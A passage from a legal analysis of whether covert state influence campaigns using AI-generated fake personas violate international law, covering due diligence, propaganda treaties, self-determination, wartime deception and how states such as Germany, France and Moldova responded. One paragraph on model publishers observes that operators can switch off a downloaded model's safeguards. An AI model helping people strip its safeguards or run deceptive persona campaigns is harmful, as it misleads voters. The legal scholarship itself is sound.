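B still faces the disputes about coercion and sovereignty if it relies on due diligence, because *Corfu Channel* protects the rights of other states and norm 13(c) concerns internationally wrongful acts. If foreigners do not violate B's rights by expressing opinions under false names, other states have no duty to stop them.

A company acting alone can't commit an unlawful intervention, so on a literal reading its host would have no wrongful act to stop. The 2015 experts evidently meant the duty to cover more, since they also asked states to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory to commit such acts. A sensible solution is to ask whether the campaign would have been unlawful if the host state had run it. Under that test, a host would rarely have to act against Version 1, might have to act against Version 2, and would have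 to act against Versions 3 and 4 if those were likely to affect enough people.

Without this solution, hiring a foreign firm would lead to a strange result. Suppose State A pays a company in State C to send the false polling dates. C's due diligence duty would clearly apply, because A is committing a wrongful act from C's territory. But State B could rely on that duty only after proving A's involvement, and it needs the duty mainly when it can't prove that.

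Some proposals require less. *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations* (Bayer, 2025) cites the Oxford Statement on foreign electoral interference, a statement by a group of legal experts. It would require states to act against cyber operations that "may have adverse consequences for electoral processes abroad", which could include operations that spread misleading information. That standard would cover Version 2 without having to settle whether it is coercive, but it might also cover a newspaper's honest mistake. Norway's position, which Bayer also discusses, is narrower. It depends on whether the activity obstructs inherently governmental functions, with elections given as an example, so it fits Version 3 best.

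### Firms, rented servers and downloadable models

A state that hosts a persona firm is the easiest target for a due diligence claim, because the firm has an office, employees and a bank account there, and the host's police can visit it. If B sends evidence that the firm is preparing false voting instructions, the host could open an investigation, preserve the firm's records and order it to stop. Bayer notes that several governments regard informing the injured state as the minimum, and that Estonia also expects technical cooperation. The host's electoral offences may protect only its own elections, which is no excuse under international law but would make quick action difficult. If the firm is only publishing opinions, the host's free-speech obligations also limit what it may do.

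A state where someone has only rented a server usually knows much less. Data centres have thousands of customers, and a government that read all their traffic to look for personas would do more harm than most campaigns. In practice, therefore, the duty begins when someone tells the host state which server is involved. The European lawyers in Chen's group think the host state must then at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation, even one that only passes through its infrastructure. It could ask the hosting company to save the logs and suspend the customer. This might give B a day or two before the operators rent another machine elsewhere.

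Timing is a larger problem for B. In the invented campaign, B discovers the personas only after the vote, when there is nothing left for the host to stop. Due diligence might then require the host to help B investigate, but it would not make the host responsible for the damage unless the host already knew about the personas or ignored earlier incidents and press reports that should have alerted it.

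Publishers of downloadable models, such as the one CopyCop modified, are further removed from the campaign. According to an article on Just Security, an online legal publication, states arguably owe a duty of care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The article covers both malfunction and misuse, and its examples of harmful use include interference in democratic processes abroad.

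This argument is more convincing for companies that operate agents than for those that only publish models. If a company runs the agents on its own servers, it can close an account after a warning, and its government can require it to do so. If a company has released a model for download, whoever runs the personas can use a copy in another country without safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The United States would probably know in general terms that someone may misuse a model such as Meta's Llama, but *Corfu Channel* concerned a particular minefield in Albanian waters, not the export of metal that somebody later made into mines.

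States might also have a wider duty to prevent harm before a publisher releases a model. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about river pollution, the ICJ required states to use all the means at their disposal to avoid activities on their territory that significantly damage another state's environment. By analogy, a government might have to make publishers test whether a model will run deceptive election campaigns. But a model that can write a persuasive letter can also write one for a persona, and operators can switch off a downloaded model's safeguards. Extending a rule about river pollution into a duty to withhold general-purpose software would be a large step.

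### Private interference with no state behind it

Bayer wants international law to deal with campaigns that no state ordered. His main example is Elon Musk, who used his platform X to support the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland before Germany's 2025 election. He also discusses Romania, whose Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024. New TikTok accounts had used AI-generated content to promote a little-known candidate in synchronised waves, but the campaign's origin remained unclear. Bayer concludes that neither case could be attributed to a state under the existing rules.

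Bayer asks whether states have positive obligations to restrain private interference from their territory, rather than loosening the control test. One possible basis is the ban on intervention itself. In October 2016 Ecuador cut off Julian Assange's internet access at its London embassy after WikiLeaks published emails that could affect the US election. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic suggested that Ecuador may have believed the ban required this. Others thought its motives were political. Bayer accepts that a single ambiguous case can't create a duty under customary law.

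Bayer is more hopeful about the no-harm principle, his name for the broader rule behind *Corfu Channel*. The classic pollution case, the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada, required serious physical damage. Bayer argues that this requirement belongs to environmental law, that *Corfu Channel* contains no such limit, and that states and scholars have since applied similar reasoning to economic harm. If the principle protects a state's rights, he reasons, it should also protect its right to hold elections. He also considers human rights duties as a basis, but he presents all of this as a way the law could develop, and the threshold for political harm is still unsettled.

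A persona campaign is an easier case for his argument than Musk's. Musk posts under his own name, so a government that had to silence him to protect foreign elections would be restricting open political speech. A host state can shut down a network of invented citizens spreading false polling dates without judging anyone's opinions. The sympathetic firm that sticks to Version 1 falls between these cases. Its speakers are fake, but its host would have to decide whether B has any right to be free of fake speakers, and few governments have accepted such a right even against other states.

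## Do older treaties on propaganda, human rights or war forbid it?

A treaty could give State B a simpler claim than the customary rules on intervention and sovereignty. If State A has joined a treaty that prohibits what its personas wrote, B doesn't have to prove coercion or argue about governmental functions. States have written several such treaties since the 1930s, but some bind few states, and most deal with broadcasters, news agencies or hate speech rather than invented people.

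### The 1936 ban on false broadcasts

The closest thing to a general treaty against foreign propaganda is the September 1936 convention on *the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (League of Nations, 1937). *Fake News and International Law* (Baade, 2018) describes it as a reaction to aggressive radio propaganda, particularly from Germany and the Soviet Union.

Article 1 requires parties to stop transmissions from their territory that incite people to acts "incompatible with the internal order or the security" of another party's territory. Article 2 covers incitement to war, and Article 3 covers incorrect statements likely to harm "good international understanding" if the people responsible for the broadcast know or ought to know they are incorrect. Parties must also quickly correct harmful errors, even those made innocently.

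The convention's rules apply even without coercion. Governments must impose them on private broadcasters as well as their own, so B would not have to show that a contractor was working for A.

The convention's main weakness is its membership. Germany, Italy and Japan never signed, and the United States stayed out because of its constitutional protection of free speech. The Soviet Union signed in 1936 but ratified only in the early 1980s, when it was accusing Western radio stations of subversion. According to the United Nations status list, the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice of withdrawal between 1982 and 1985. France said its new broadcasting law did not appear compatible with the treaty.

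More than thirty states remain in the treaty, including Russia, Brazil, India, Egypt, Norway, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia. The United States, China, Iran, Israel and Ukraine are not among them. The treaty therefore does not apply to Iranian agents who pose as Americans. It also does not protect the United States, France, Canada or Germany, where Russia's CopyCop network imitated news outlets.

Estonia or Latvia could invoke the convention against Russia but could not take Russia to court under it, because the Soviet Union ratified it with a reservation that no dispute may go to arbitration or a court unless every party agrees. The other socialist states that joined made similar reservations. East Germany noted in an internal paper that it would not have to change any of its laws, although the Eastern bloc was producing plenty of propaganda. Baade found that no state had applied the convention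 by 2018.

### Could a radio treaty reach social media?

Baade thinks the treaty could cover the internet. The English text refers to "broadcasting", which could include the internet, but the equally authentic French text uses *radiodiffusion*, which means transmission by radio waves rather than cables. When two authentic versions of a treaty conflict, lawyers look to its purpose. The drafters were worried about a technology that let foreigners speak directly to a country's population while its government could not effectively respond. Social media fits that description at least as well as radio did.

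This argument is convincing for public posts and videos. It is weaker for a private conversation between a persona and a voter, which is more like a telephone call. The location of the equipment also matters, because the duties concern transmissions from a party's own territory. State A runs its personas from servers at home, but it could avoid the duties by renting servers in B. Baade makes a similar distinction for the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik, whose broadcasts from their Berlin facilities would fall outside the convention.

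The requirement of harm to "good international understanding" excludes some false stories about domestic politics. In 2016 a false story circulated that Hillary Clinton was running a child-trafficking ring from a Washington pizzeria. Baade doubts that the treaty would cover it even if it came from abroad, because the story had no international component. The same doubt applies to the forged bank records in Version 2, unless they show a bribe from a foreign government, and to the false polling date in Version 3. State B could reply that relations suffer once it discovers who spread the lie, but then the requirement would exclude almost nothing.

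The treaty also does not prohibit misleading presentation. In January 2016 a 13-year-old girl went missing in Berlin for about 30 hours, and Russian television reported her aunt's claim that foreigners had abducted and raped the girl. The police found that this had not happened. According to Baade, RT and Sputnik reported the claims and the official denials accurately but framed the case as proof that refugees had made German cities unsafe. More than 700 people demonstrated outside the Chancellery. Baade calls the coverage distorted rather than false news and concludes that it did not violate Article 3. He thinks the law should tolerate distorted news because governments could too easily abuse a ban.

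In Version 1, the "retired nurse" lies about at least one thing, her former job. The drafters understood incorrectness in its ordinary sense, so Article 3 might literally apply. But that lie does not by itself set one nation against another, and the rest of what she writes is opinion. Version 4 is a much clearer case, because calling on a crowd to storm a counting centre is the kind of incitement that Article 1 describes.

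### Corrections, hatred and a disputed declaration

The United Nations' 1953 *Convention on the International Right of Correction* does not prohibit anything that State A's personas might write. It lets a state that objects to a false or distorted news dispatch send its own version of the facts to any state party where the dispatch appeared. That party must pass the correction to news organisations within five days, whatever it thinks of the facts. If it refuses, the UN Secretary-General must publicise the correction.

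The treaty had 17 parties in 2018, and Baade found no case in which a state had used it. It also fits personas poorly. A "news dispatch" is material in the form that news agencies normally send to newspapers and broadcasters before publication, and it must come from abroad through an agency or a correspondent. A correspondent working abroad needs a valid passport or similar document that identifies him as one, which the seven journalists invented by Iranian operators did not have. Even if the treaty applied, it would help B little, because B can already publish a denial online within minutes but has no way to reach the people who believed the personas.

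The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty, has more than 170 parties. Article 20 requires them to outlaw propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, said in 1983 that governments should also refrain from such propaganda themselves, whether its aims are domestic or foreign. The United States joined with a reservation protecting free speech, and China has signed but not ratified the treaty.

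Article 20 does not cover lies in general, and none of the four versions clearly falls within it. Version 4 is directed at election officials, but it would clearly fall within Article 20 if the personas instead accused an ethnic minority of rigging the count and urged the crowd to attack its members.

The UN General Assembly's 1981 declaration on intervention and interference, resolution 36/103, is much broader. It calls on states to abstain from defamatory campaigns and hostile propaganda aimed at interfering in other states' internal affairs. It also gives states a right and a duty to combat false or distorted news that can be interpreted as such interference. The declaration would clearly cover Version 2 and might cover Version 1.

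However, the declaration is not a treaty, and powerful Western states opposed it, as Abhijeet Shrivastava points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *Tackling Foreign Election Interference Through Self-Determination* (2023). That makes it much weaker evidence of customary law than the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, which no state voted against. States split along the same lines in 1989, when the General Assembly voted 113 to 23, with 11 abstentions, to condemn attempts to sway elections. Later versions of that resolution, up to 2005, received even less support, according to Philipp Rothkirch in Völkerrechtsblog's *Foreign Election Interference* (2022).

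The Western objection has some force, because governments could use a duty to combat "distorted" news to justify censorship. But many of the states that supported these resolutions had recently been colonies or had experienced covert foreign attempts to change their governments. Shrivastava complains that current writing on election interference largely ignores these states' views and practice.

### Does impersonating citizens corrupt a people's choice?

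The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin has a theory, based on the right of self-determination, that fits invented citizens better than any of these texts. Both of the UN's 1966 human rights covenants, the ICCPR and its counterpart on economic, social and cultural rights, open with the same article, which gives all peoples this right, by which they "freely determine their political status". *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?* (Ohlin, 2017) argues that lawyers had focused on the American state when the real victim was the American people. On this view, an election expresses a people's will, and a foreign government that secretly takes part replaces their will with its own, which it can do without coercing anyone.

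Ohlin explains the idea further in the Center on National Security's *Election Interference* (2020), an interview about his book. Every democracy keeps outsiders from voting, and many keep them from funding campaigns, because otherwise the result would no longer be the choice of its own people. Ohlin applies the same reasoning to the debate before the vote. He doesn't object to foreigners commenting on social media, provided it is clear that they are outsiders. He found it insidious that the Russians were "masquerading as Americans" in 2016. Ohlin writes in *A Roadmap for Fighting Election Interference* (2021) that foreign support for a candidate violates self-determination when it is done "systematically, surreptitiously, and covertly".

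By that standard, Version 1 is unlawful, because A's intelligence service secretly ran the "retired nurse" and thousands like her.

The legal scholar Nicholas Tsagourias reaches a similar result by looking at the content. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, quotes his view that disinformation replaces the authentic process of self-determination with "an artificially constructed process". That describes Version 2 well, but applies less clearly to sincere arguments made under a false identity.

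Critics object that the right of self-determination was designed for other cases. Colonies used it to claim independence, and even Ohlin concedes that it has "largely lain fallow" since decolonization. Schmitt, of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, thinks it is "simply not meant to apply" where the people concerned are all citizens of one state. Rothkirch answers this well by pointing out that the covenants refer to "all peoples" and that the drafting records show governments meant to include peoples that already had a state.

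State practice is a bigger problem for Ohlin. In Rothkirch's survey of official positions, governments mostly discussed vote tampering or the disruption of elections, and they applied the rules on intervention and sovereignty. Rothkirch replies that self-determination is a treaty right, so lawyers should interpret it by its wording, context and purpose instead of looking for a settled custom. He is right about the method, but the key word in the article is "freely". If the treaty's parties have rarely treated covert propaganda as a violation in almost sixty years, a court would hesitate to find one.

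Another problem is how to know what the people wanted before they voted. Ohlin first proposed comparing the election with what would have happened without the interference, but nobody can do that for State A's campaign. His later test works better because it concerns how the foreign state took part rather than who won.

Ohlin also has to deal with America's own record of meddling in foreign elections. He distinguishes interference that frustrates democratic self-government from interference that supports it. This distinction would allow Radio Free Europe, which might fail a test based on concealment. But it would leave the interfering government to decide whether its target is a real democracy, and most governments would probably decide in their own favor.

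Shrivastava worries that, without a threshold, a single misleading Facebook post by a foreign official could violate a people's right to self-determination. He would consider an operation's scale, duration, content and social context. He also wants states to agree that certain kinds of campaign are wrongful without proof of their effects, including coordinated campaigns that use technology to "feign domestic origin" before major political events. State A's use of 5,000 personas would be wrongful if states agreed to this.

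The right would at least bind most of the relevant governments. Russia and Iran have joined both covenants. China has not ratified the ICCPR but has been a party to the other covenant since 2001, so the shared article binds it too. Shrivastava argues that courts could interpret the customary right of self-determination the same way, which would extend that interpretation to states outside both treaties.

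### Human rights across borders

Individual voters in B also have rights. Article 19 of the ICCPR protects the right to hold opinions without interference and the freedom to seek and receive information. Article 25 protects the right to vote in elections that express voters' free will. The Human Rights Committee has said that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". Forged bank records and fake personas posing as neighbours could both count as manipulation under that standard. The right to hold an opinion is harder to invoke, because commentators associate violations of it with brainwashing and mind-altering drugs.

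The covenant's individual rights are hard to apply here because these voters do not live in State A. Under Article 2, each party owes those rights to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Human Rights Committee extends this to anyone within a state's "power or effective control", such as a prisoner its soldiers hold abroad. A state running a persona has no such control over a foreign user, who can close the app. This is another reason some lawyers prefer to rely on the right to self-determination. The duty to respect that right has no territorial limit, as Rothkirch notes.

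Some scholars read Article 2 more broadly. They argue that a state must "respect" rights everywhere, because that only requires leaving people alone, but must "ensure" them only where it has control, because that requires protecting people. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2010 that the United States should give more weight to the case for obligations abroad. Other agencies resisted, and the Obama administration did not adopt his view. Ohlin observes that the US position makes it awkward for the country to accuse Russia of violating Americans' rights under the covenant.

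State B could find some support in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023). The European Court of Human Rights held that Britain owed privacy rights to two men living abroad if its agencies intercepted their communications in Britain. State A's staff and servers are also all on its own territory. But the court reasoned that the interference with privacy happened where the agencies handled the communications, while manipulation seems to happen where the voter reads the persona's messages.

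Portugal's delegate told the UN's Global Mechanism in July 2026 that states had at times violated the guarantee of free expression "regardless of frontiers" by sponsoring online disinformation to discredit other countries' institutions, according to the UN transcript. If this broad reading is correct, a state can breach the human rights of people in another country without controlling anyone there. The delegate did not explain why the duty applies across borders, or how lying to a voter violates her freedom of expression. A campaign might do so by drowning out real voices with thousands of false ones, but that would be hard to show for most of the campaigns that investigators have exposed.

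The same statement described the protection of anonymous speech as a binding duty, which limits how B can respond. Requiring everyone to prove their identity before posting would stop many of the personas but also expose dissidents, abuse victims and people who want privacy. State A cannot claim freedom of expression for its personas, because that right belongs to people and private organisations, not to a foreign intelligence service.

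### How the four versions fare in peacetime

The table assumes that State A and State B have joined the relevant treaty and that B can prove who ran the personas. It leaves out the 1953 convention, which prohibits none of this.

| Rule | Version 1: opinions | Version 2: fabricated facts | Version 3: false voting instructions | Version 4: incitement to riot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 convention, if it covers social media | Probably not | Only if the lie has an international element | Probably not | Yes |
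| Article 20 of the ICCPR | No | No | No | Only if it incites hatred of a protected group |
| 1981 declaration (not binding) | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-determination, on Ohlin's view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual rights, if they apply abroad | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes, if people are hurt or lose their vote |

Self-determination matters most for Version 1, which most governments would consider lawful under the rules on intervention and sovereignty. B would be relying on a scholarly theory, but one that directly addresses the impersonation.

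For Version 3, a violation of human rights law would not depend on large numbers of people being affected. Article 25 protects each citizen's right to vote, so even one person who stayed home because of a false polling date would have lost something it protects. The only difficulty is whether A owed her that right.

In Version 4, the 1936 convention could help B even if nobody rioted, because Article 1 concerns the character of the transmission rather than its effect. But only a few dozen states could make that argument, and none appears ever to have tried.

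### If the two states are at war

State A and State B are at peace. If they were fighting, the law of armed conflict would also apply, and it allows a great deal of deception. Governments still argue at the UN about how to acknowledge that this law applies online, but its main rules on deception are old. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, permits ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. In March 2022 hackers placed a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. This was probably a lawful ruse because it was an attempt to mislead enemy troops.

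The law of war prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting him to trust in a protection that this law provides and then betraying that trust. A persona that posed as a Red Cross worker and lured soldiers to a meeting where they were shot would be a clear example.

The law is less clear on romantic deception. Ukrainian hackers told the Financial Times in 2022 that they had posed as attractive women online, persuaded Russian soldiers near Melitopol to send photographs, and passed the soldiers' location to Ukraine's military. This looks more like a ruse than perfidy. Pretending to be a civilian can be perfidious, but the soldiers seem to have trusted the women because they were flattered, not because the law protects civilians.

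A warring state also may not threaten civilians with violence mainly to spread terror among them. State A could therefore use personas to tell B's citizens that the war was lost, even if this was false, but not to threaten them with a massacre to cause panic. The Fourth Geneva Convention also forbids an occupying power to use propaganda to get local people to volunteer for its forces. If Russia used invented Ukrainians to recruit in occupied Ukraine, it would violate this rule even if every claim about pay and conditions was accurate.

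A state must not encourage war crimes either. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ found that the United States had done so by giving the contras a manual on psychological operations that advised "neutralizing" judges and other officials. Supplying the manual, like funding the contras, was a breach by the United States itself. If A's personas urged civilians to kill captured pilots, B could rely on the same reasoning.

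A campaign during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran resembled Version 4. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified more than 50 fake X accounts that used AI-generated material to encourage Iranians to revolt. It thought the most likely operator was an Israeli agency or a contractor that one closely supervised. Around the time Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison on 23 June, the accounts urged people to go there and free the inmates. The law of armed conflict does not generally forbid states from encouraging uprisings in enemy territory. But warring states must take constant care to spare civilians, and sending a crowd towards a site under attack is hard to reconcile with that duty.

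The wartime permission to deceive also applies only to the enemy, so it does not weaken the rules that protect other countries. If the Russian state was behind Dark Clark, its war with Ukraine gave it no additional right to frighten people in La Paz about their water supply.

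## Do targeted states say the law was broken?

Targeted governments seldom say in public that a covert campaign broke international law, though they are more willing than before to name the state behind it and to impose sanctions. State B's arguments would be stronger if other governments had made them, because most of the rules that might protect B are customary, and the content of such rules depends partly on what states do and say when they discover a campaign.

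### A long history of meddling

The political scientist Dov Levin studies what he calls partisan electoral interventions, attempts by a foreign power to help or hinder a candidate or party. In *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (Oxford University Press), he counts 117 between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. They occurred in about one of every nine competitive national elections for the executive, and roughly two thirds were covert. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extends the data to 2014 and adds older cases he had missed, which raises the total by 37.4%, to about 160.

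These figures cover much more than propaganda. Lahmann's 2020 survey, *Information Operations and the Question of Illegitimate Interference under International Law*, gives American and Soviet examples. In Italy in 1948, the CIA funded the Christian Democrats and spread false stories about communist leaders. Before West Germany's 1980 election, Soviet intelligence falsely linked the conservative candidate to right-wing groups. Other interventions were open, and in Yugoslavia in 2000 Western states openly supported Slobodan Milosevic's opponents. Levin found that open interventions were much more likely than covert ones to help the favoured side.

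Frequent practice by two great powers does not by itself show that international law allows the practice. Custom also requires *opinio juris*, the belief that the law permits or requires the conduct, and states rarely express that belief about conduct they hide. Many governments torture prisoners and deny it, and nobody infers a right to torture from this. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ reasoned that a state confirms a recognised rule if it breaks the rule and then pleads an exception to it.

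The comparison with torture has limits, because treaties explicitly ban torture but no treaty bans covert electoral propaganda in general. On the *Lotus* view, State A doesn't need a permissive rule anyway. The history helps State A mainly by making it harder for State B to show that states have accepted a prohibition.

B could answer that it is only applying the old ban on intervention to new facts, not proposing a new rule. Lahmann accepts that lawyers may interpret customary rules this way. But when they interpret a treaty, they have to consider how its parties have applied it since it was adopted, and he argues that the same must be true of custom. State practice therefore matters even if B relies on a rule that everybody accepts.

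During the Cold War, the states that made legal objections to foreign influence were mostly not the ones that complain about it now. The 1981 declaration against hostile propaganda passed by 102 votes to 22, with support only from the Warsaw Pact and the Non-Aligned Movement. The Soviet Union often argued that Western news coverage of politics in socialist countries was unlawful intervention. Western governments insisted that only coercion counted as unlawful intervention, partly because they feared a rule that would cover honest journalism. That position now makes it harder for them to call Russian campaigns illegal.

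### The United States after 2016

In his *Statement on United States Actions in Response to Malicious Cyber Activity* of 29 December 2016, Obama (2016) accused Russia of violating "established international norms of behavior". He imposed sanctions on two Russian intelligence services, four officers and three companies, closed two Russian compounds and expelled 35 people he described as intelligence operatives. The White House (2016) also called Russia's actions "unacceptable".

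This is a weaker precedent for State B than it looks. Obama referred to the theft and release of data but did not mention the fake American personas run by the St. Petersburg troll farm. The expulsions may not have been about the election, because the administration's fact sheet, archived by the American Presidency Project, lists them as a response to Russian harassment of American diplomats. Vladimir Putin called the American measures "unfriendly steps" in the Kremlin's *Statement by the President of Russia* (2016). That phrase is close to the definition of retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response.

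The United States acted against the troll farm later, in February 2018, when prosecutors brought the conspiracy charges that Corn cites. The Treasury imposed sanctions the next month. One accused company contested the charges, and prosecutors dropped the case against it in 2020. The charges and sanctions were based on American law, so nobody had to decide whether Russia had broken international law. Lahmann found that, up to 2020, the US government had never asserted that the 2016 campaign violated American sovereignty or any other rule of international law.

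### Romania and Moldova

Romania reacted more drastically than any other targeted state when its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election. The judges found that the TikTok campaign for a little-known candidate had used digital technology and AI without transparency and in breach of electoral law, and had not declared its funding. They applied Romania's constitution and electoral law, and did not rule on whether another state had violated international law. The judgment is therefore strong evidence that Romania took the manipulation seriously, but little evidence of its view of international law.

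Moldova did name Russia as the state responsible. Before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, President Maia Sandu told the European Parliament that the Kremlin wanted to "capture Moldova through the ballot box". Moldovan officials accused Russia of buying votes, spreading disinformation and preparing riots. In the week before the vote, police searched about 250 places and detained 74 people over the alleged riot plan. Sandu was describing a threat to national security, and the police were enforcing Moldovan criminal law. If the evidence of planned riots was sound, Moldova had the same kind of claim as State B in Version 4, the version with the strongest argument that an unlawful intervention took place.

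### Germany, France and Storm-1516

Germany and France have accused Russia over Storm-1516, an operation that uses staged videos, invented witnesses and imitation news sites. Of the versions considered here, Storm-1516 most resembles Version 2.

Germany summoned the Russian ambassador on 12 December 2025 over alleged cyberattacks and interference in that February's federal election. *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged election interference and cyberattacks* (Issel and Blackburn, 2025) reports that the influence operation accused Robert Habeck, the Green Party's leading candidate, of involvement in a corruption scandal worth millions of euros. Manipulated videos also appeared to show ballot papers in Leipzig that left out the far-right Alternative für Deutschland. The foreign ministry concluded that Russia had "sought to influence and destabilise" the election. Its spokesperson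 described artificially generated investigative reports, deepfakes and fabricated witness statements (*Berlin summons Russian ambassador over increase in hybrid attacks*, Cyprus Mail, 2025).

WTOP's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025) reports that the ministry condemned "repeated and unacceptable attacks" and said that such interference systematically undermines trust in state institutions. That wording is very close to an example of unlawful intervention in Germany's own 2021 position, which describes disinformation that badly erodes trust in political institutions. Germany therefore had a legal argument available but did not use it in its reported public statements. One explanation is that the 2021 position requires serious consequences, which Germany may have been unable to prove.

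The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) also condemned Russia's "destabilizing activities" without claiming that they broke any law or norm. It called them "unworthy of a permanent member" of the UN Security Council. The ministry was responding to a report by Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, which had linked Storm-1516 to 77 campaigns since 2023.

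The French Foreign Ministry used stronger words for hacking. Its *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) accused a Russian intelligence unit of breaking into defence ministry email accounts, among other targets. The ministry again called the conduct unworthy, but added that it was contrary to the UN's framework for responsible state behaviour, which Russia has endorsed. France's foreign minister also described hacking, including an attack on Emmanuel Macron's 2017 campaign, as a violation of international norms, according to Digital Watch's *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks on Olympic and election targets*. French diplomats probably left norms out of the statement on Storm-1516 deliberately. They may have thought that the UN framework, which states wrote mainly to address attacks on computers, was less useful against fake news reports.

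France now faces another campaign before its presidential election in April 2027. Meduza's *How Russia is impersonating French news outlets* (2026) reported in August that at least three cases had come to light in two weeks. Storm-1516 used AI-generated deepfakes and manipulated voices against likely candidate Raphaël Glucksmann, his partner and a journalist, according to the OECD incident database entry *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026). Glucksmann and another presidential hopeful, Gabriel Attal, filed criminal complaints, and Politis' *Paris Investigates Suspected Russian Meddling in 2027 Election* describes the resulting investigation. Attal's lawyers complained about numerous X accounts, some impersonating French and foreign media, and Attal warned that the election "could be rigged". Both politicians filed their complaints under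 French law, so the complaints are not statements of France's view of international law.

| Accuser | Conduct | Public wording | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, December 2016 | Theft and release of data | "violation of established international norms" | Sanctions |
| France, May 2025 | Storm-1516 | "destabilizing", "unworthy" | Public condemnation |
| Moldova, September 2025 | Vote-buying, disinformation, alleged riot plan | "capture Moldova through the ballot box" | Arrests |
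| Germany, December 2025 | Storm-1516, hacking, sabotage | "unacceptable", "influence and destabilise" | Ambassador summoned, support for EU sanctions |
| France, July 2026 | Hacking | "unacceptable", contrary to the UN framework | EU sanctions |

### What the words mean in law

"Unacceptable" has no legal meaning. Governments use it for lawful acts that they dislike, such as tariffs, as readily as for crimes.

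"Interference" is harder to interpret. The Friendly Relations Declaration says that states may choose their political systems "without interference in any form", but courts and most governments treat coercive intervention as the unlawful act. In 2018 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, called foreign efforts to undermine confidence in democratic institutions "interference". Lahmann considers it significant that the G7 avoided the stronger word, "intervention". Translation can also obscure the distinction. The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement between Western and communist states, bans intervention in other countries' affairs. Its Russian text uses a word that can mean either non-intervention or non-interference, so the two sides could accept the same sentence and disagree about what it prohibited.

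Accusing a state of violating norms is more serious, because that state is supposed to share them. But norms are voluntary in UN cyber diplomacy. "International norms" can include law in everyday speech, and Obama may have meant it that way. Government lawyers presumably checked his statement, though, and could easily have changed the phrase to "international law".

Only an allegation that the campaign violated international law is direct evidence of *opinio juris*. The EU came close to making one in December 2024, when it imposed its first sanctions under a new system for Russian "hybrid" activities, a term for hostile acts such as sabotage, hacking and disinformation. European Interest's *EU issues first listings in response to Russian hybrid threats* describes the measures as a response to Russia's "disregard for international law". But the targets included both a disinformation network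 in Africa and a Russian military unit that the EU held responsible for assassinations. An assassination abroad is plainly unlawful, so the phrase does not prove that the EU considered disinformation unlawful too.

### Do lawful responses imply a lawful campaign?

Three days after Germany summoned the ambassador, the EU extended these sanctions to 12 more people and two more entities, including analysts at Kremlin-linked institutions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU expands sanctions against Russia due to hybrid and cyber threats* (2025). In a draft decision, the Council of the EU proposed listing John Mark Dougan, whom it described as publicly accused of operating the CopyCop websites and supporting Storm-1516. A later round brought the sanctions list to 69 people and 19 entities, according to Politis' *EU Imposes New Sanctions Over Russian Hybrid Threats and Disinformation*. The EU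 freezes their assets and forbids its citizens and companies to give them money.

State A could argue that such responses imply the campaigns were lawful, and that Germany would have done more than issue a summons and impose a few sanctions if it thought Russia had broken international law. Some lawyers reason the same way about espionage.

But governments respond in the same way to acts that are clearly unlawful. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Prime Minister Theresa May accused Russia of an "unlawful use of force" and expelled 23 Russian diplomats. A state may expel diplomats whether or not the other side has broken the law, so the expulsion itself reveals little about whether the targeted state thinks the original act was unlawful.

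A state's failure to mention international law is not much more revealing. Germany blamed Russia for an attempted attack in Leipzig in August 2026. *Statement by Foreign Minister Wadephul at a joint press conference* (2026) announced that Germany would close the Russian consulate in Bonn, end the lease of a Russian cultural centre in Berlin and propose new EU sanctions. Wadephul called Russia's war in Ukraine illegal but did not say that the Leipzig attack broke international law. France summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires over the same incident and described Russia's hybrid attacks as an "irresponsible escalation" in the French Foreign Ministry's *Russia* (2026). Nobody would conclude from Wadephul's omission that Germany considers sabotage on its territory lawful. If governments leave out the law even when responding to an attempted attack, State A can't infer much when they leave it out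 of a statement about fake videos.

Germany announced "countermeasures" over Storm-1516, but the word is too ambiguous to serve as a legal claim. Lawyers reserve it for otherwise unlawful acts that become permissible because the other state broke the law first, which would imply that Germany considered Russia's conduct unlawful. In ordinary speech, however, it can mean any response, and the only measure the ministry mentioned was support for new EU sanctions on individuals.

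Prosecutions are limited evidence because they allege illegality under national law, and every state also criminalises foreign spying. Lahmann thinks that some national laws should still count as relevant practice. He distinguishes general bans on "fake news", which authoritarian governments often use against opponents at home, from measures directed specifically at foreign operations. Australia punishes covert foreign interference, for example, and Sweden has an authority for "psychological defence". He argues that, unlike espionage laws, such measures protect a people's right to self-determination, which international law recognises, so they imply at least a view that the foreign operation is unlawful.

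This argument is partly circular because it works best if covert propaganda violates self-determination, which is the point in dispute. Even so, Lahmann is right to treat a law about foreign operations as more relevant than one used to jail local bloggers.

### How many states have published a legal position?

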